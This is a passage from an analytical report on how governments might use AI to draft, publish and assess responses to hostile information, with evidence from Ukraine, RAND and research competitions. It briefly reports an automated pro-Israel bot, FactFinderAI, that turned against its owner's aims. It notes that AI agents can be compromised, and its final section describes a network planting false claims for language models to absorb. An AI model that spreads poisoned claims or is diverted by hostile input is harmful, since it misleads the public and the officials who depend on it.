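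RAND based this on interviews with experts and a workshop, so it shows what practitioners want rather than how well the machines perform. RAND also found the department poorly prepared to use generative AI in influence work. There was no department-wide plan, users lacked training, and it was unclear who had the authority to do what. Unclear authority can delay approval, so a draft that takes a minute to write can still wait all night while officers work out who may sign it. In November 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition*, from the US Joint Special Operations University, urged special forces to write AI into their doctrine, including for real-time analysis of public sentiment and for messages to counter deepfakes.

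Ukraine's Foreign Ministry uses an AI-generated spokesperson to present consular news but not to write it, although the ministry is sometimes cited as a government that already lets AI speak for it. It introduced the spokesperson, Victoria Shi, in May 2024. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA launches AI to inform on consular issues* (2024), the then foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, justified the project by the wartime need to speed everything up. Voice of America's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* reports that, according to the ministry, her statements were "written and verified by real people" and AI supplied only the visual part. Each video carries a QR code linking to the same text on the ministry's website, so viewers can check that it is genuine. The ministry saved the time of filming a diplomat, but its staff still did the drafting and checking.

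The ministry may have gone further since. In a mid-2026 commentary for the Atlantic Council, the journalist Ryan Prior writes that its AI tool produces official statements in 30 languages. At the launch, Danshyna's *Meet «Victoria»* reported two, English and Ukrainian. Prior doesn't explain whether the tool writes the statements or translates and voices what officials have written. If it only translates them, even cautious institutions accept that use of machines.

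*Generative AI Technologies as a Tool for Counter-Narratives to Russian Propaganda* (Baranets and Osadtsa, 2025) examines Ukrainian government and civil-society projects that use generative AI for counter-narratives, and warns that such use could erode public trust. In one example of this risk, Ukraine's parliament used an AI-generated image to illustrate an X post about a Russian missile strike on Dnipro that killed 44 people. The Global Governance Institute reports that users shared the image without realising that it didn't come from the scene, and argues that it gave Russian propagandists something to use. Nothing in the Institute's report suggests that the parliament's X account was automated, so human control over publication doesn't guarantee good judgement.

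Human approval can also involve almost no review. DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) describes a pro-Israeli website, Words of Iron, that gives users selected posts to answer and generates the replies. Users copy and paste the reply on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but on X the tool can fill it in, so a logged-in user only has to press the publish button. The user approves every message but doesn't have to read it. A ministry's duty officer would have more at stake than a volunteer, but probably no more time per message if drafts kept arriving.

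### Machines that publish

The speed argument extends beyond drafting. If approval is the slowest remaining step, the argument also supports removing it, so that a machine answers hostile posts while a person watches and can intervene. Yet it is hard to find anyone who defends this under their own name. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia come fairly close by calling for government AI that spreads counter-narratives, but they don't specify whether a person should approve each message. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses", but he also left open whether a person should approve them.

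The clearest description of automatic release comes from a list of equipment that Special Operations Command would like to buy. The command wants automated systems that collect what people are posting, analyse the situation and "respond with messages" that suit its objectives, because it says events online move too fast for its personnel. Read literally, this puts no person between the analysis and the reply. A spokesman for the command, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that Pentagon policy requires human oversight and decision-making for all such systems. The Intercept doesn't report that anyone has built one.

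The command also wants the software to investigate people who try to discredit its messages and to write messages aimed at them personally. American law and policy generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans, but a message posted abroad can easily reach them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that defensive and offensive uses of these systems are "two sides of the same coin". The objection is strongest here because software that can quickly find and answer a hostile network can do the same to critics, and nobody would see each message before it went out.

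At least one automatic system of this type has run during a war. Arab News' *Israeli-designed AI bot publishes pro-Palestinian messages* (2025) dates the development of FactFinderAI, an X account that promoted Israeli narratives, to the start of the war in Gaza in October 2023. The account mainly replied to other people's posts, with 151,000 replies and 15 posts of its own according to The New Arab's *Israeli ‘propaganda’ AI bot turns itself into 'pro-Palestine machine'*. In early 2025 the press reported that it had begun to work against its apparent purpose. According to Middle East Eye's *'White colonizers': Pro-Israel AI account turns against Zionism*, it criticised pro-Israeli accounts it had once promoted, called Israeli soldiers "white colonizers" and denied some of the acts Hamas committed on 7 October 2023. Coverage draws heavily on the Israeli newspaper Haaretz and the monitoring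 group FakeReporter, and it isn't clear whether the Israeli state had any part in the account.

The models behind FactFinderAI were weaker than today's, and a newer one would presumably contradict its owner less often. But even an error rate of one in a thousand would have produced about 150 bad replies in that account's lifetime. That would embarrass an anonymous account, but if a ministry published the replies, each would count as the word of the state. Outsiders may also cause errors on purpose. Khlaaf points to research showing how easily people can compromise AI agents and divert their behaviour, and an enemy would have good reason to try this on a system that reads and answers hostile posts all day.

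Automatic release looks most defensible when an officer has approved in advance a reply to a likely rumour and the conditions for publishing it. The machine would then only have to recognise when those conditions are met, and the reply would be immediate but still written by someone accountable. This might work well for a claim whose truth doesn't change, such as one based on a document that investigators have already shown to be fake. It would work less well for the rumour about the brigade, because the brigade may have moved since the officer approved the reply.

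## Whether analysts spend their effort on reading instead of responding

A common argument for automation is that analysts spend so much time reading hostile material that they have little left to respond to it. Reading here includes finding, translating, sorting and summarising what others have published. The argument holds only if four things are true: most of an analyst's hours go to reading, machines can do that reading well enough, the hours saved will go to responding, and more responding will bring better results, such as fewer people fleeing along the wrong road. If any of these is false, machine reading may still be worth having, but it will improve the response less than the argument implies.

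CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* made a similar case for American intelligence agencies in 2020. It argued that analysts were receiving far more material than they could process, and that software should sort it so they had time to apply their expertise. The time saved would go to better analysis rather than to responding.

### How much of the day goes to reading

People who do or study this work mostly agree that reading and gathering take up much of the day, but hardly anyone gives a number. The blogger osintimes, who leads a team that works from public sources, complains in *Why I'm Automating OSINT Workflows to Put the 'Analysis' Back into Intelligence* that analysts spend more hours gathering than interpreting. The post sets a target of giving them back 80% of their time but contains no measurement of how they spend it now. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) write in *Technology Innovation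 and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* that US Air Force analysts are often too busy with routine tasks to do larger strategic analyses.

The most recent testimony is in *Piloting the Integration of AI-Driven Detection Methods to Counter Disinformation* (Stampe and Grimme, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 practitioners in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, including people from the armed forces, federal agencies and the police. Stampe and Grimme didn't count hours either, but they conclude that substantial resources still go to acquiring, managing and filtering data, and that current tools are valuable mainly because they help with those tasks. One army project manager had to keep explaining to colleagues that the team could not "read the internet".

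No published time-use study of analysts who track hostile information has turned up, so the claim that they spend most of their effort on reading instead of responding rests on testimony. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. When the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, tried to describe an intelligence analyst's daily work, they noted that much of it is secret and that the job varies widely between agencies. Some of the witnesses also build or recommend automation, which is a reason to be cautious about the word "most".

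"Reading" also covers tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Osintimes lists clicking, collecting, formatting and summarising. Copying posts into a spreadsheet takes hours but little judgement, whereas working out whether a soldiers' channel is joking already requires some of the judgement used in a threat assessment. Even a reliable figure for the total effort spent on reading would not show how much of it a machine could take over.

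### How well machines read

*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually detailed account of military analysts trying out a system that reads for them. SmartBook drafts situation reports, which summarise a crisis for decision-makers. The researchers tested it mainly on news of Russia's war against Ukraine.

The study began with interviews of ten military analysts who had between one and ten years' experience of writing intelligence reports. Nine saw AI as a way to do better work, not just faster work. Six were happy to let an AI system run and then review its output as they would a junior colleague's, because situation reports follow standard procedures. The other four wanted close control, including over the system's sources and the report's narrative.

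SmartBook divides a crisis into two-week periods and groups news summaries that concern the same event. It gives each group a headline, which it uses to search for more articles. A language model, GPT-4, then writes questions about the event, such as what motivated an attack or what might follow from it. A smaller model picks out sentences that seem to answer each question, and another scores whether they do. GPT-4 then writes a short summary of the five best passages, with links to the sources. According to Gangi Reddy and colleagues, a senior analyst in a human team usually thinks up the questions and a junior one gathers the material. SmartBook does some of both jobs, so it already goes beyond monitoring.

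All ten analysts agreed that SmartBook would help them write situation reports, and eight found its information accurate and reliable. The analysts said its main benefit would be saving time, but the researchers never timed them. In a separate exercise, raters judged that at least 82% of 125 questions had some strategic value. Student evaluators compared summaries for 50 questions and scored SmartBook's at 4.17 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.83 for a language model with web search.

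The editing test is more informative. A senior analyst with a decade of experience edited 94 of the summaries to meet professional standards, leaving 15% of them unchanged. Across all the text, deletions came to only 2.3%, but insertions came to 49.6%. The analyst expanded a two-sentence summary about Russia's use of kamikaze drones to six sentences, adding details such as the drones' low price, their effect on civilians who watch them hover, and the possibility that Moscow was running short of long-range missiles.

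Gangi Reddy and colleagues take the few deletions as a sign that the drafts give analysts a good foundation. That seems fair, but the many insertions mean the analyst still had to supply much of the background and interpretation. The analyst marked more than half of the summaries as incomplete and 18.6% as inaccurate. In an automatic check, the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of the sentences. One summary of a missile strike on Dnipro reads as though Kyrylo Tymoshenko, then an official in the president's office, were a 15-year-old girl among the dead. A foreign analyst in a hurry might miss this error, though anyone who followed Ukrainian politics would spot it immediately.

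SmartBook used 2023 models, and current ones would presumably make fewer such errors. But SmartBook also read news articles without trying to judge whether a source was credible, and a stronger model wouldn't remove that limitation. The rumour about the brigade, with its false map and fake video, would be a harder test. A specialist at a German federal agency told Stampe and Grimme that analysing text would be of little use on TikTok. SmartBook therefore supports the claim that machines can summarise the news for analysts, but it barely tests whether they can read hostile material.

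Cipher, a Canadian system, is closer to the task. The Kyiv Independent's *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe* describes it as an AI agent that finds Russian disinformation in English under a user's supervision. It maps where the material is spreading, covers periods as recent as the last 24 hours, and shows which themes Russian networks are pushing each day. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina and Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta lead the project. Its engineers are now training Cipher on Russian-language material, and McQuinn hopes to pilot it in the Baltic states and eventually in Ukraine.

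The evidence that Cipher saves time comes from one user. Marcus Kolga, who runs the monitoring platform DisinfoWatch and has 20 years' experience of reporting on foreign interference, tested an early version. He said that an analysis piece that usually took "maybe half a day to a day" now took a few hours. He also called the results "scarily accurate", but the article gives no error rate. Kolga isn't an independent tester, because he had worked with McQuinn on a report in 2023.

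His estimate also allows for very different savings. If "a few hours" means three, Cipher saved him a quarter of his time if the work used to take half a day, or four hours, and more than 60% if it took a full eight-hour day. Kolga still compiles the finished report himself, setting out the facts and the history behind a Russian story, which presumably takes much of the remaining time.

Stampe and Grimme found that the organisations their interviewees described did not yet widely use clustering and analysis with language models for this kind of reading. Some public agencies avoid AI tools altogether because they can't find out where the data would go or how the developers trained the model.

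### What faster reading does to the clock

In a hypothetical case, an office takes ten hours to answer a hostile post, and a machine makes the reading ten times faster. If reading took 60% of that time, it falls from six hours to 36 minutes, and the answer goes out after 4.6 hours. If reading took 30%, it falls from three hours to 18 minutes, and the answer goes out after 7.3 hours. In general, if the whole process takes T hours, reading takes a share p of it, and a machine makes the reading s times faster, the new total time is T × (1 − p + p/s) hours.

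Once reading is ten times faster, the total time saved depends far more on reading's share of the cycle than on any further gain in reading speed. Nobody seems to have published that share for an office that responds to hostile information.

Testimony from busy analysts doesn't show how much of the public's wait is spent on reading, because analysts describe the hours they work rather than the total time an answer takes. Suppose an answer takes ten hours, and for four of them a finished draft sits in an inbox awaiting clearance. The staff work for the other six hours, and if 60% of that work is reading, they read for 3.6 hours. If a machine makes the reading ten times faster, their work falls to less than 2.8 hours. They can truthfully say that the machine has more than halved their work, but the answer still takes almost seven hours to appear.

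Much of the reading analysts do doesn't delay any answer. An analyst who checks two hundred channels in a morning and finds nothing worth answering has spent time but kept nobody waiting. Automating that work frees staff but doesn't make responses faster. But software that runs through the night can detect a rumour at six in the evening that staff would otherwise find at eight the next morning. For an office without a night shift, this may be the largest time saving, and it wouldn't appear in any count of staff hours.

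Waiting time is hard to measure from outside. *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, published by The Cipher Brief (an American publication unrelated to the Canadian software of the same name), describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds. They may then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, or for someone to validate the sources or approve the finished product. The article gives no measurements.

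According to Stampe and Grimme, such delays can arise because police analysts have to decide whether a case is theirs before they begin, and may have to pass it to someone else. Investigators sometimes hand over a case halfway through, once they realise that a campaign is domestic rather than foreign. One armed forces expert wasn't sure when a police matter becomes a military one. Software could suggest which office should take a case, but it can't require that office to accept it.

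Any office could find its own bottleneck by logging when a post appeared, when somebody noticed it, when the assessment and the draft were ready, and when the answer went out. After a few months, the log would show whether faster reading, an extra press officer or a second person with authority to sign would save the most time.

### Where the saved hours go

Checking the machine's work takes up part of the time it saves. Few studies have measured this in information analysis, but *DealsFlow* (2026), a study of software that screens start-ups for investors, gives an idea of the size of the effect. It compared two analysts on 20 applications, one working by hand and the other reviewing the software's report. Analyst time fell from 44.7 minutes per application to 18.9, half of which the analyst spent on verification and correction. Because the software also took about six minutes to run, elapsed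 time fell by 44%, while analyst time fell by 58%. The trial was small, and the researchers didn't check whether the two analysts reached the same conclusions.

Checking hostile material will probably take longer than checking start-ups' claims, because start-ups may exaggerate but don't usually forge maps. A machine that reads ten times as many channels will also pass on more items for somebody to examine, which reduces the time saved. Software can reduce the work, too, if it helps staff decide what to ignore. For example, LetsData uses alerts to advise clients not to respond to a story unless it starts to grow.

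In a second trial from outside the field, analysts spent the time they saved on closer scrutiny. Participants in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) sorted emails to find those written by fraudsters. Those who had an AI agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than those without, but roughly the same average time across all emails. The agent seems to have helped them concentrate on dangerous messages, but it didn't free any time for other work.

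Analysts mostly want to spend the time they save on analysis. Those who tried SmartBook hoped to concentrate on thorough analysis and strategic planning. Osintimes wants to use the time to test competing hypotheses and for "red teaming", in which colleagues challenge an assessment from the adversary's point of view. These are good uses of an expert's time and may well lead to better answers later, but they don't get an answer onto local radio the same evening.

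How organisations divide the work is a further obstacle. Stampe and Grimme found that the people who need an analysis are often not the people who produce it, and may belong to a different institution. Analysts can also resist taking on work beyond the analysis. When units had to evaluate the effects of decisions they had supported, a specialist at a federal agency objected to doing this for the press officer, saying it was "not our task". In Ukraine, time saved on assessment at the CCD can go to drafting at the Centre for Strategic Communication only if a manager moves people or money.

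Managers may not know that they have saved hours to reassign. Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence impact on future intelligence analysis* cites surveys of private companies in which nearly half had not measured how AI was affecting their workers. Whether analysts spend the saved hours on responding therefore depends largely on managers planning for it, and there is little reason to expect it otherwise.

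Some of the reading may also be worth keeping because analysts learn from it. Someone who has followed a hostile channel for two years knows its habits and notices when its tone changes. If juniors no longer gather the material, they may never learn to ask the questions that seniors ask. This is plausible, but direct evidence is hard to find. *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation* (Kalenský and Osadchuk, 2024) comes closest, arguing that nobody can notice a deviation from the norm without constantly monitoring the norm. Software can do some of that monitoring, such as counting stories to detect a sudden rise in those about one town.

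Experienced readers also misjudge what they have read. Before the full-scale invasion, Ukrainian analysts saw Russian media publish more and more hostile coverage of their country. Ksenia Iliuk of LetsData told Kalenský and Osadchuk that she had looked for reasons to think the signs did not point to a full-scale invasion. The philosopher Volodymyr Yermolenko recalled people who had the facts but retreated into wishful thinking. Years of reading had taught them what to look for but had not made the conclusion easier to accept. An office that automates most of its reading could still have each analyst read a few channels directly every day, which would take little time and preserve some of the knowledge that comes from reading.

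### What held back responses in Ukraine

Ukraine can show what limits responses when a state takes reading very seriously. Kalenský and Osadchuk conducted 22 interviews with officials, soldiers, journalists, activists and business people in May and June 2023 for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki. The interviewees described extensive and repetitive monitoring. Ministries, military bodies, the CCD, the Centre for Strategic Communication and many civil-society groups each followed the information environment in their own way.

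Most interviewees were content with this overlap. If one group missed a story or lost power in a blackout, another would probably catch it, and a finding was more reliable when several groups reached it independently. Kalenský and Osadchuk tried with the CCD to count the people working against disinformation. They estimated that the civil servants likely numbered in the high hundreds, but couldn't count the volunteers. They don't report how many of these people mainly read, so the figure can't show how many hours a machine would save. But several groups were reading the same posts and saw that as an advantage, so a shortage of readers doesn't seem to be the main limit on their responses.

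Ukrainian officials gained speed mainly by avoiding formal procedures. Taras Dzyuba of the armed forces said these would be slow because several people would have to approve each step and analyse its risks, so his colleagues coordinated directly with one another. The Foreign Ministry had written a plan in the summer of 2021 that assigned tasks to each department and covered what to do if mobile networks failed. In the weeks before the invasion, officials decided to refute every Russian story that might serve as a pretext for war, and the foreign minister posted a denial every two or three hours.

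This depended on a willingness to act before anyone was sure of the best action. Kalenský and Osadchuk describe practitioners who preferred a quick, imperfect reaction to a long discussion, and who corrected mistakes afterwards. A CCD official told them that "any kind of communication is better than no communication at all". The approach evidently produces many responses. It also saved Ukraine time on deliberation and approval, which people who want a larger role for machines often assume cannot be shortened.

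The remaining obstacles had little to do with reading. In the first days of the invasion there was hardly any official information, so people turned to Telegram channels for news. In the Donbas, Ukraine's largest transmitters had a capacity of 10 kilowatts, while Russia built 30-kilowatt ones. People in occupied areas often couldn't receive Ukrainian news at all. Faster reading by analysts would not make Ukraine's transmitters stronger. The CCD also lacked the resources to be very active in Africa, Latin America and Asia, where more staff hours and machine translation would help.

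Better reading could still help analysts choose what to answer. Iliuk complained that most agencies and civil-society groups acted on gut instinct. Oleksandra Tsekhanovska, an expert on countering disinformation, argued that it is too late once a hostile operation reaches its audience, so analysts need constant monitoring and quantitative data to detect its preparation. If she is right, machine reading matters most before the operation begins to reach people, when the state can still warn them about it.

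These interviews are limited as evidence. Practitioners were describing their own work, which nobody timed, and Kalenský and Osadchuk were looking for lessons that would inspire other countries. The interviews also predate today's language models. They can't show that more responses bring better results, because the interviewees thought it almost impossible to measure the effect of Russian operations. They treated that uncertainty as a reason to respond anyway.

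Kalenský and Osadchuk describe the monitoring units of many other European states as often underfunded and understaffed, and cite a 2022 Czech government analysis that concluded the country couldn't even detect a serious wave of disinformation. A machine that reads all night could allow an office of four people to respond to the rumour about the brigade, which they would otherwise miss. In Kyiv, where several groups would probably see the rumour within the hour, the same machine would mostly free people for other work.

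## How reliable automated threat assessment is without human review

A list of threats that software compiles without human review is only as reliable as the software's judgements. Threat assessment combines several tasks, which get harder in roughly this order: recognising a narrative, spotting manipulation, detecting accounts that work together, establishing who is behind them, and estimating the harm. Researchers have published test results for the first two tasks. They have tested the next two much less thoroughly, and no test of harm estimation has turned up.

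Most of these tests used models released between 2022 and 2024, several generations behind those in use in October 2026. No comparable result was found for a 2026 model. Newer models would probably do better when the answer is in the text, but that won't help much when the evidence is elsewhere.

### Recognising a narrative

In December 2025, the NATO centre in Riga published *AI in Support of StratCom* (Barbu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), which tested five language models on 19 English and four Latvian news articles, mainly about the damage to a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in October 2023. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemini Pro, and Mistral Large and Mistral Nemo from the French company Mistral. They had to list the people, places and events in each article, rank them by importance, link them and outline the plot.

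The models usually found the main actors but listed unimportant details alongside them. GPT-4 gave a "regular news briefing" the same importance as Russia and the Finnish president, and several models treated the Mediterranean as important to a story about the Baltic. GPT-4 also labelled Russia a location instead of an actor. In Latvian, GPT-4 and Llama labelled NATO and the EU as locations too. A system that treats Russia as a place can't record that Russia did something, only that something happened there.

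The models did better at choosing topics from a prepared list that included decoys. An expert had assigned 96 topics across 14 of the English articles. Llama found 78 of them (a recall of 81%) and added 16 that the expert hadn't chosen, so 83% of its choices matched the expert's (its precision). On the Latvian articles the best model, Mistral Large, found 15 of 22 topics but added 18 others, and Mistral Nemo found only five. Good results in English evidently don't guarantee good results in a smaller language, so a Ukrainian office would need its own tests.

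Parts of the test may overstate the models' accuracy. Annotators checked importance scores that the models had already produced instead of first assigning their own, and a person who sees a plausible score may simply accept it. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the annotators compared the scores with the articles to reduce it. In a separate test of sentiment, the researchers counted only the answers a model gave. GPT-4 scored 100% on events in English with 14 answers, whereas Mistral Large gave 47 and got 44 right. The percentages measure precision and don't show what GPT-4 missed. The topic test may instead understate accuracy, because it treated the expert's choices as correct and a model lost marks for any sensible topic the expert had overlooked.

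A bigger limitation is that the articles came from mainstream outlets such as Reuters and the BBC. Barbu and colleagues excluded tabloids and highly partisan media, so they tested how well models understand ordinary news, which is easier than recognising a hostile narrative.

An international research competition came closer to that task. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) gave teams news articles in five languages about the war in Ukraine and about climate change. Their systems had to match each article to narratives from a fixed list. For the war, these included "Russia is the Victim" and "Discrediting Ukraine", each divided into narrower versions.

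Two trained annotators labelled each article, and they often disagreed. On the narrow labels, their agreement was 0.462 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the recommended minimum of 0.667. On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Agreement was 0.642 in Bulgarian and 0.388 in English. Piskorski and colleagues point out that annotators agree even less on some tasks of similar complexity, and they had curators settle the differences. Even so, if trained readers can't agree on which narrative an article contains, a machine's low score partly reflects vague labels, and a high score may mean only that the machine has learned one team's labelling habits.

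One of the competing teams, Blombach, Doan Dang and colleagues (2025), compared several methods in *Narrlangen at SemEval-2025 Task 10*. They got better results from fine-tuning a multilingual model, which means training it further on labelled examples, than from prompting large language models. But somebody has to identify and label a narrative before a fine-tuned model can learn it, so in a war the model is likely to miss or misclassify new narratives.

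### Spotting manipulation

*The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes a competition to build systems that detect manipulation, defined as using rhetorical techniques to influence readers without clear factual support. The competition used 9,557 posts from Ukrainian Telegram channels, in which media experts working with the newsroom Texty had marked ten techniques, including loaded language, cherry-picking and appeals to fear. Of the 51 teams that registered, 22 submitted systems.

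The organisers scored the systems by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The best system scored 0.494 at naming the techniques in a post and 0.641 at marking the manipulative passages. The lower figure is an average over the ten techniques, so a rare one such as the straw man, found in 345 posts, counts as much as loaded language, found in 4,932. It doesn't mean that the system misread half the posts. Deciding only whether a post is manipulative would be easier, but the competition didn't score that.

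The winning team used Gemma 2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. The runner-up scored 0.470 at naming techniques with a 2-billion-parameter version of the same model, combined with data about the posts. The teams' methods differed in other ways, but the small gap between their scores suggests a larger model alone wouldn't solve the problem.

These scores probably overstate how well the systems would work in practice. Kyslyi and colleagues note that the training and test posts could come from the same channels and period. A deployed system would have to assess posts from channels that were not in its training data, about events that happened after it was trained.

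About 76% of the Russian-language posts in the data were manipulative, compared with 62% of the Ukrainian-language ones. A model trained on these posts could learn to treat Russian itself as a sign of manipulation, which would be unfair to the many Ukrainians who speak it. Nobody seems to have checked whether the winning systems did this.

Even a perfect detector of manipulation wouldn't reliably detect threats. The ten techniques include "euphoria" and "glittering generalities", which are common in patriotic posts meant to raise morale. Before the labelling began, Texty asked Ukrainian journalists and analysts which manipulations might be acceptable during the active phase of the war. An office would have to make that choice before using such a tool, or the tool would flag encouragement from the office's own side along with the enemy's threats. The tool could also miss the rumour about the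 brigade, because a flat statement that the brigade has left its positions could do all the damage without any rhetorical technique.

### Detecting coordination

Shared hashtags can be a sign of coordination. In *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames*, Burghardt, Chen and Lerman (2024) linked two accounts if both had posted the same three or more hashtags in the same order. They cite earlier work in which this rule had high precision and recall on many sets of known operations, but they don't repeat the figures.

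The rule gave strange results on new data. Among 5.9 million posts about the 2022 French election, it flagged 29,000 accounts, which had produced 45.5% of the posts. One cluster contained 94% of those accounts. A single hidden operator is unlikely to have run them all, and supporters who copy a campaign's hashtags would also match the rule. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that the choice of keywords and accounts in the data may have raised the proportion.

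The smaller clusters show why coordination is weak evidence of a threat. The second largest in the French data urged President Macron to help Ukraine. In posts collected around a US–Philippine military exercise in 2023, the largest cluster advertised a Bollywood film. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, correctly identified that cluster's goal from its posts, so an analyst could have discarded the cluster after reading one line. Detecting coordination and reading content therefore work better together, but they still don't identify the operator.

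### Who is behind a campaign

Burghardt and colleagues also ran an early test of whether a language model could identify the country behind an operation. They gave GPT-3.5 expert-compiled descriptions of 126 past operations and had it write ten posts of the kind each operation might have published. They then gave those posts back to GPT-3.5 and asked which country was responsible, which country was the target and what the political goal was. Three models, including GPT-3.5, judged whether the answers matched the experts' descriptions.

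The model's answers matched the correct ones far more often than a simple baseline's did, except when the model had to name the category of political goal without seeing the list of categories. But the test was very easy, because the posts were based on the correct answers and some gave them away, with hashtags such as #DiscreditKurz for an operation against the Austrian politician Sebastian Kurz. Burghardt and colleagues call the results an upper bound.

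GPT-3.5 did worse on real posts. Burghardt and colleagues took 20 posts from each of three periods, all from the cluster of appeals for Macron to help Ukraine. The model attributed the posts from before the first round of voting to Russia and those from after it to France. The posts attacked Russia, and the model apparently confused the country they were about with the country they came from. In a wartime centre, this error would mean labelling an appeal for help as a Russian operation.

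Burghardt and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, already an inferior model in March 2024, partly because GPT-4 would have cost about 20 times as much. A current model would probably detect that the posts were hostile to Russia, but it still couldn't determine from their wording whether volunteers, a political party or a government had organised them.

Attribution needs evidence from outside the posts. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the Riga centre and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communication, divides this evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence includes who registered a website and where its server is. Behavioural evidence covers how accounts operate, and contextual evidence covers what they claim, when, and who benefits. Payments often provide the strongest proof, but usually only platforms or the police can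 see them. Platforms restricted researchers' access to their data in 2024 and 2025.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a Russian website that originated a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. The site's registration listed a "Private Person", it shared a server address with about 1,700 other sites, and it used free security certificates that require no proof of identity. Many harmless websites have all these features. They are more suspicious here because the site belongs to a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Software can collect the technical details in seconds, but if it simply added up weak signs like these, it would flag many harmless sites.

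Identifying who ran an operation may not settle how far a state is responsible for it. Smith and colleagues adapt a ten-degree scale of state responsibility from cyber security. Near the middle of the scale, a state may encourage an operation that others control, support it informally, or secretly coordinate it. Distinguishing these cases can require correspondence or contracts that outsiders never see. After a detailed study of one Russian campaign about corruption in Ukraine, Smith and colleagues expressed high confidence in a range from informal support to coordination, rather than choosing one degree.

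A single score from a machine doesn't show how uncertain the assessment is, and readers can interpret the number differently. In Smith and colleagues' comparison of scales, 70 out of 100 falls under "medium" on one and "high confidence" on another. They recommend defining each grade and reporting a range, since the evidence may be strong for an official account and weak for the anonymous accounts that repeat it.

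Human analysts face most of these limits too, and the EU's diplomatic service left most of its 2025 incidents unattributed. The main argument against automated attribution is therefore that a model may attribute an incident that a careful analyst would leave unattributed.

### How much harm a message may do

Researchers can test a narrative classifier because people can label articles, however imperfectly. To test an assessment of harm, they would need to know what readers did after seeing a message and what those readers would have done without it. Almost nobody has that information, so nobody can calculate how often a machine or a human analyst misjudges harm.

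Automated systems therefore have to rely on proxies for harm. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing what to investigate by its reach, signs of coordination, and fit with current events or known hostile aims. Software can estimate all of these, and they are reasonable grounds for deciding what to read first, but they work badly in a local emergency. If 3,000 people see the rumour about the brigade and half of them live beside the only road out of town, it may be more dangerous than a video with a million views abroad, but a tool that ranks by reach would put the video first.

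A language model might judge the danger as well as a duty officer if it had the map, road conditions and the brigade's latest report, but no published test shows whether it can.

### When real threats are rare

Even a tool with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because hostile items are a small share of the items it checks. Suppose a system checks 100,000 items a day, of which 500 are hostile. If it catches 90% of the hostile items and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will produce 450 correct alerts and 4,975 false ones, so about 92% of its alerts will be false.

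If an automated system screens 100,000 items a day, 500 of them hostile, and detects 90% of the hostile items, it correctly flags 450 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,500 harmless items, it produces 4,975 false alerts, for a total of 5,425 alerts a day. Its precision is therefore about 8%, meaning that roughly eleven out of every twelve alerts are false.

Even if the system caught all 500 hostile items, precision would rise only to about 9%. Wrongly flagging fewer harmless items would improve it much more. If the system flagged 1% of them instead of 5%, there would be 995 false alerts and precision would be 31%. At 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alerts and precision would be 82%.

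The system in this example is also about 95% accurate, because it judges 94,975 of the 100,000 items correctly. That is roughly the standard a Ukrainian official gave Solopova. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate but useless. A government setting a standard should ask for precision and recall, measured on its own daily traffic.

The traffic matters because researchers usually test on collections with far more hostile or manipulative material than the real flow contains. About 68% of the Telegram posts in the Ukrainian competition were manipulative. On a collection with that mixture, the system in the example, unchanged, would have a precision of about 97%. The organisers of the competition on narratives likewise used software to pick out articles likely to contain what they were looking for. This makes sense for research, since a random sample would contain few useful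 examples, but a buyer can't assume a tool will be as precise at work as it was in the test.

Burghardt and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2, to sort posts from the Philippine collection by subject. About 5% of the test posts concerned domestic politics, and only 16% of the posts that the model put in that category belonged there. Crime was even rarer, at about 2%, yet about 75% of the posts that the model labelled as crime were about crime, presumably because such posts use distinctive words. A classifier can therefore identify rare posts reliably if they look different from the rest. Hostile posts often don't, because their authors copy the way local people write.

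A second model could check the first one's alerts. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on 405 of the 450 real threats and about 249 of the 4,975 false alarms. Precision would rise from 8% to 62%, but the two models together would miss 95 threats instead of 50. In practice, their mistakes wouldn't be independent. Models trained on similar text will probably misread the same soldier's joke in the same way, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

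The example also treats every item as separate, but many are copies. Software that groups copies might reduce 5,425 alerts to a few hundred stories. But grouping is also risky, because a tool that fails to recognise a new hoax may miss every copy, and the 50 missed items could all belong to the one story that mattered that day. The usefulness of the alerts also depends on what reviewers do with them.

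### False material planted for language models

The error rates given so far apply when nobody is trying to change them. A hostile state can change them by publishing false material for language models to absorb, which may be the purpose of the Portal Kombat network. The network publishes the same claim on many sites and in several languages. When developers collect web pages to train a model, they gather these copies, and the model may learn the claim as if it were common knowledge. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up the claim sooner, because it may retrieve the planted pages as soon as somebody asks about the subject.

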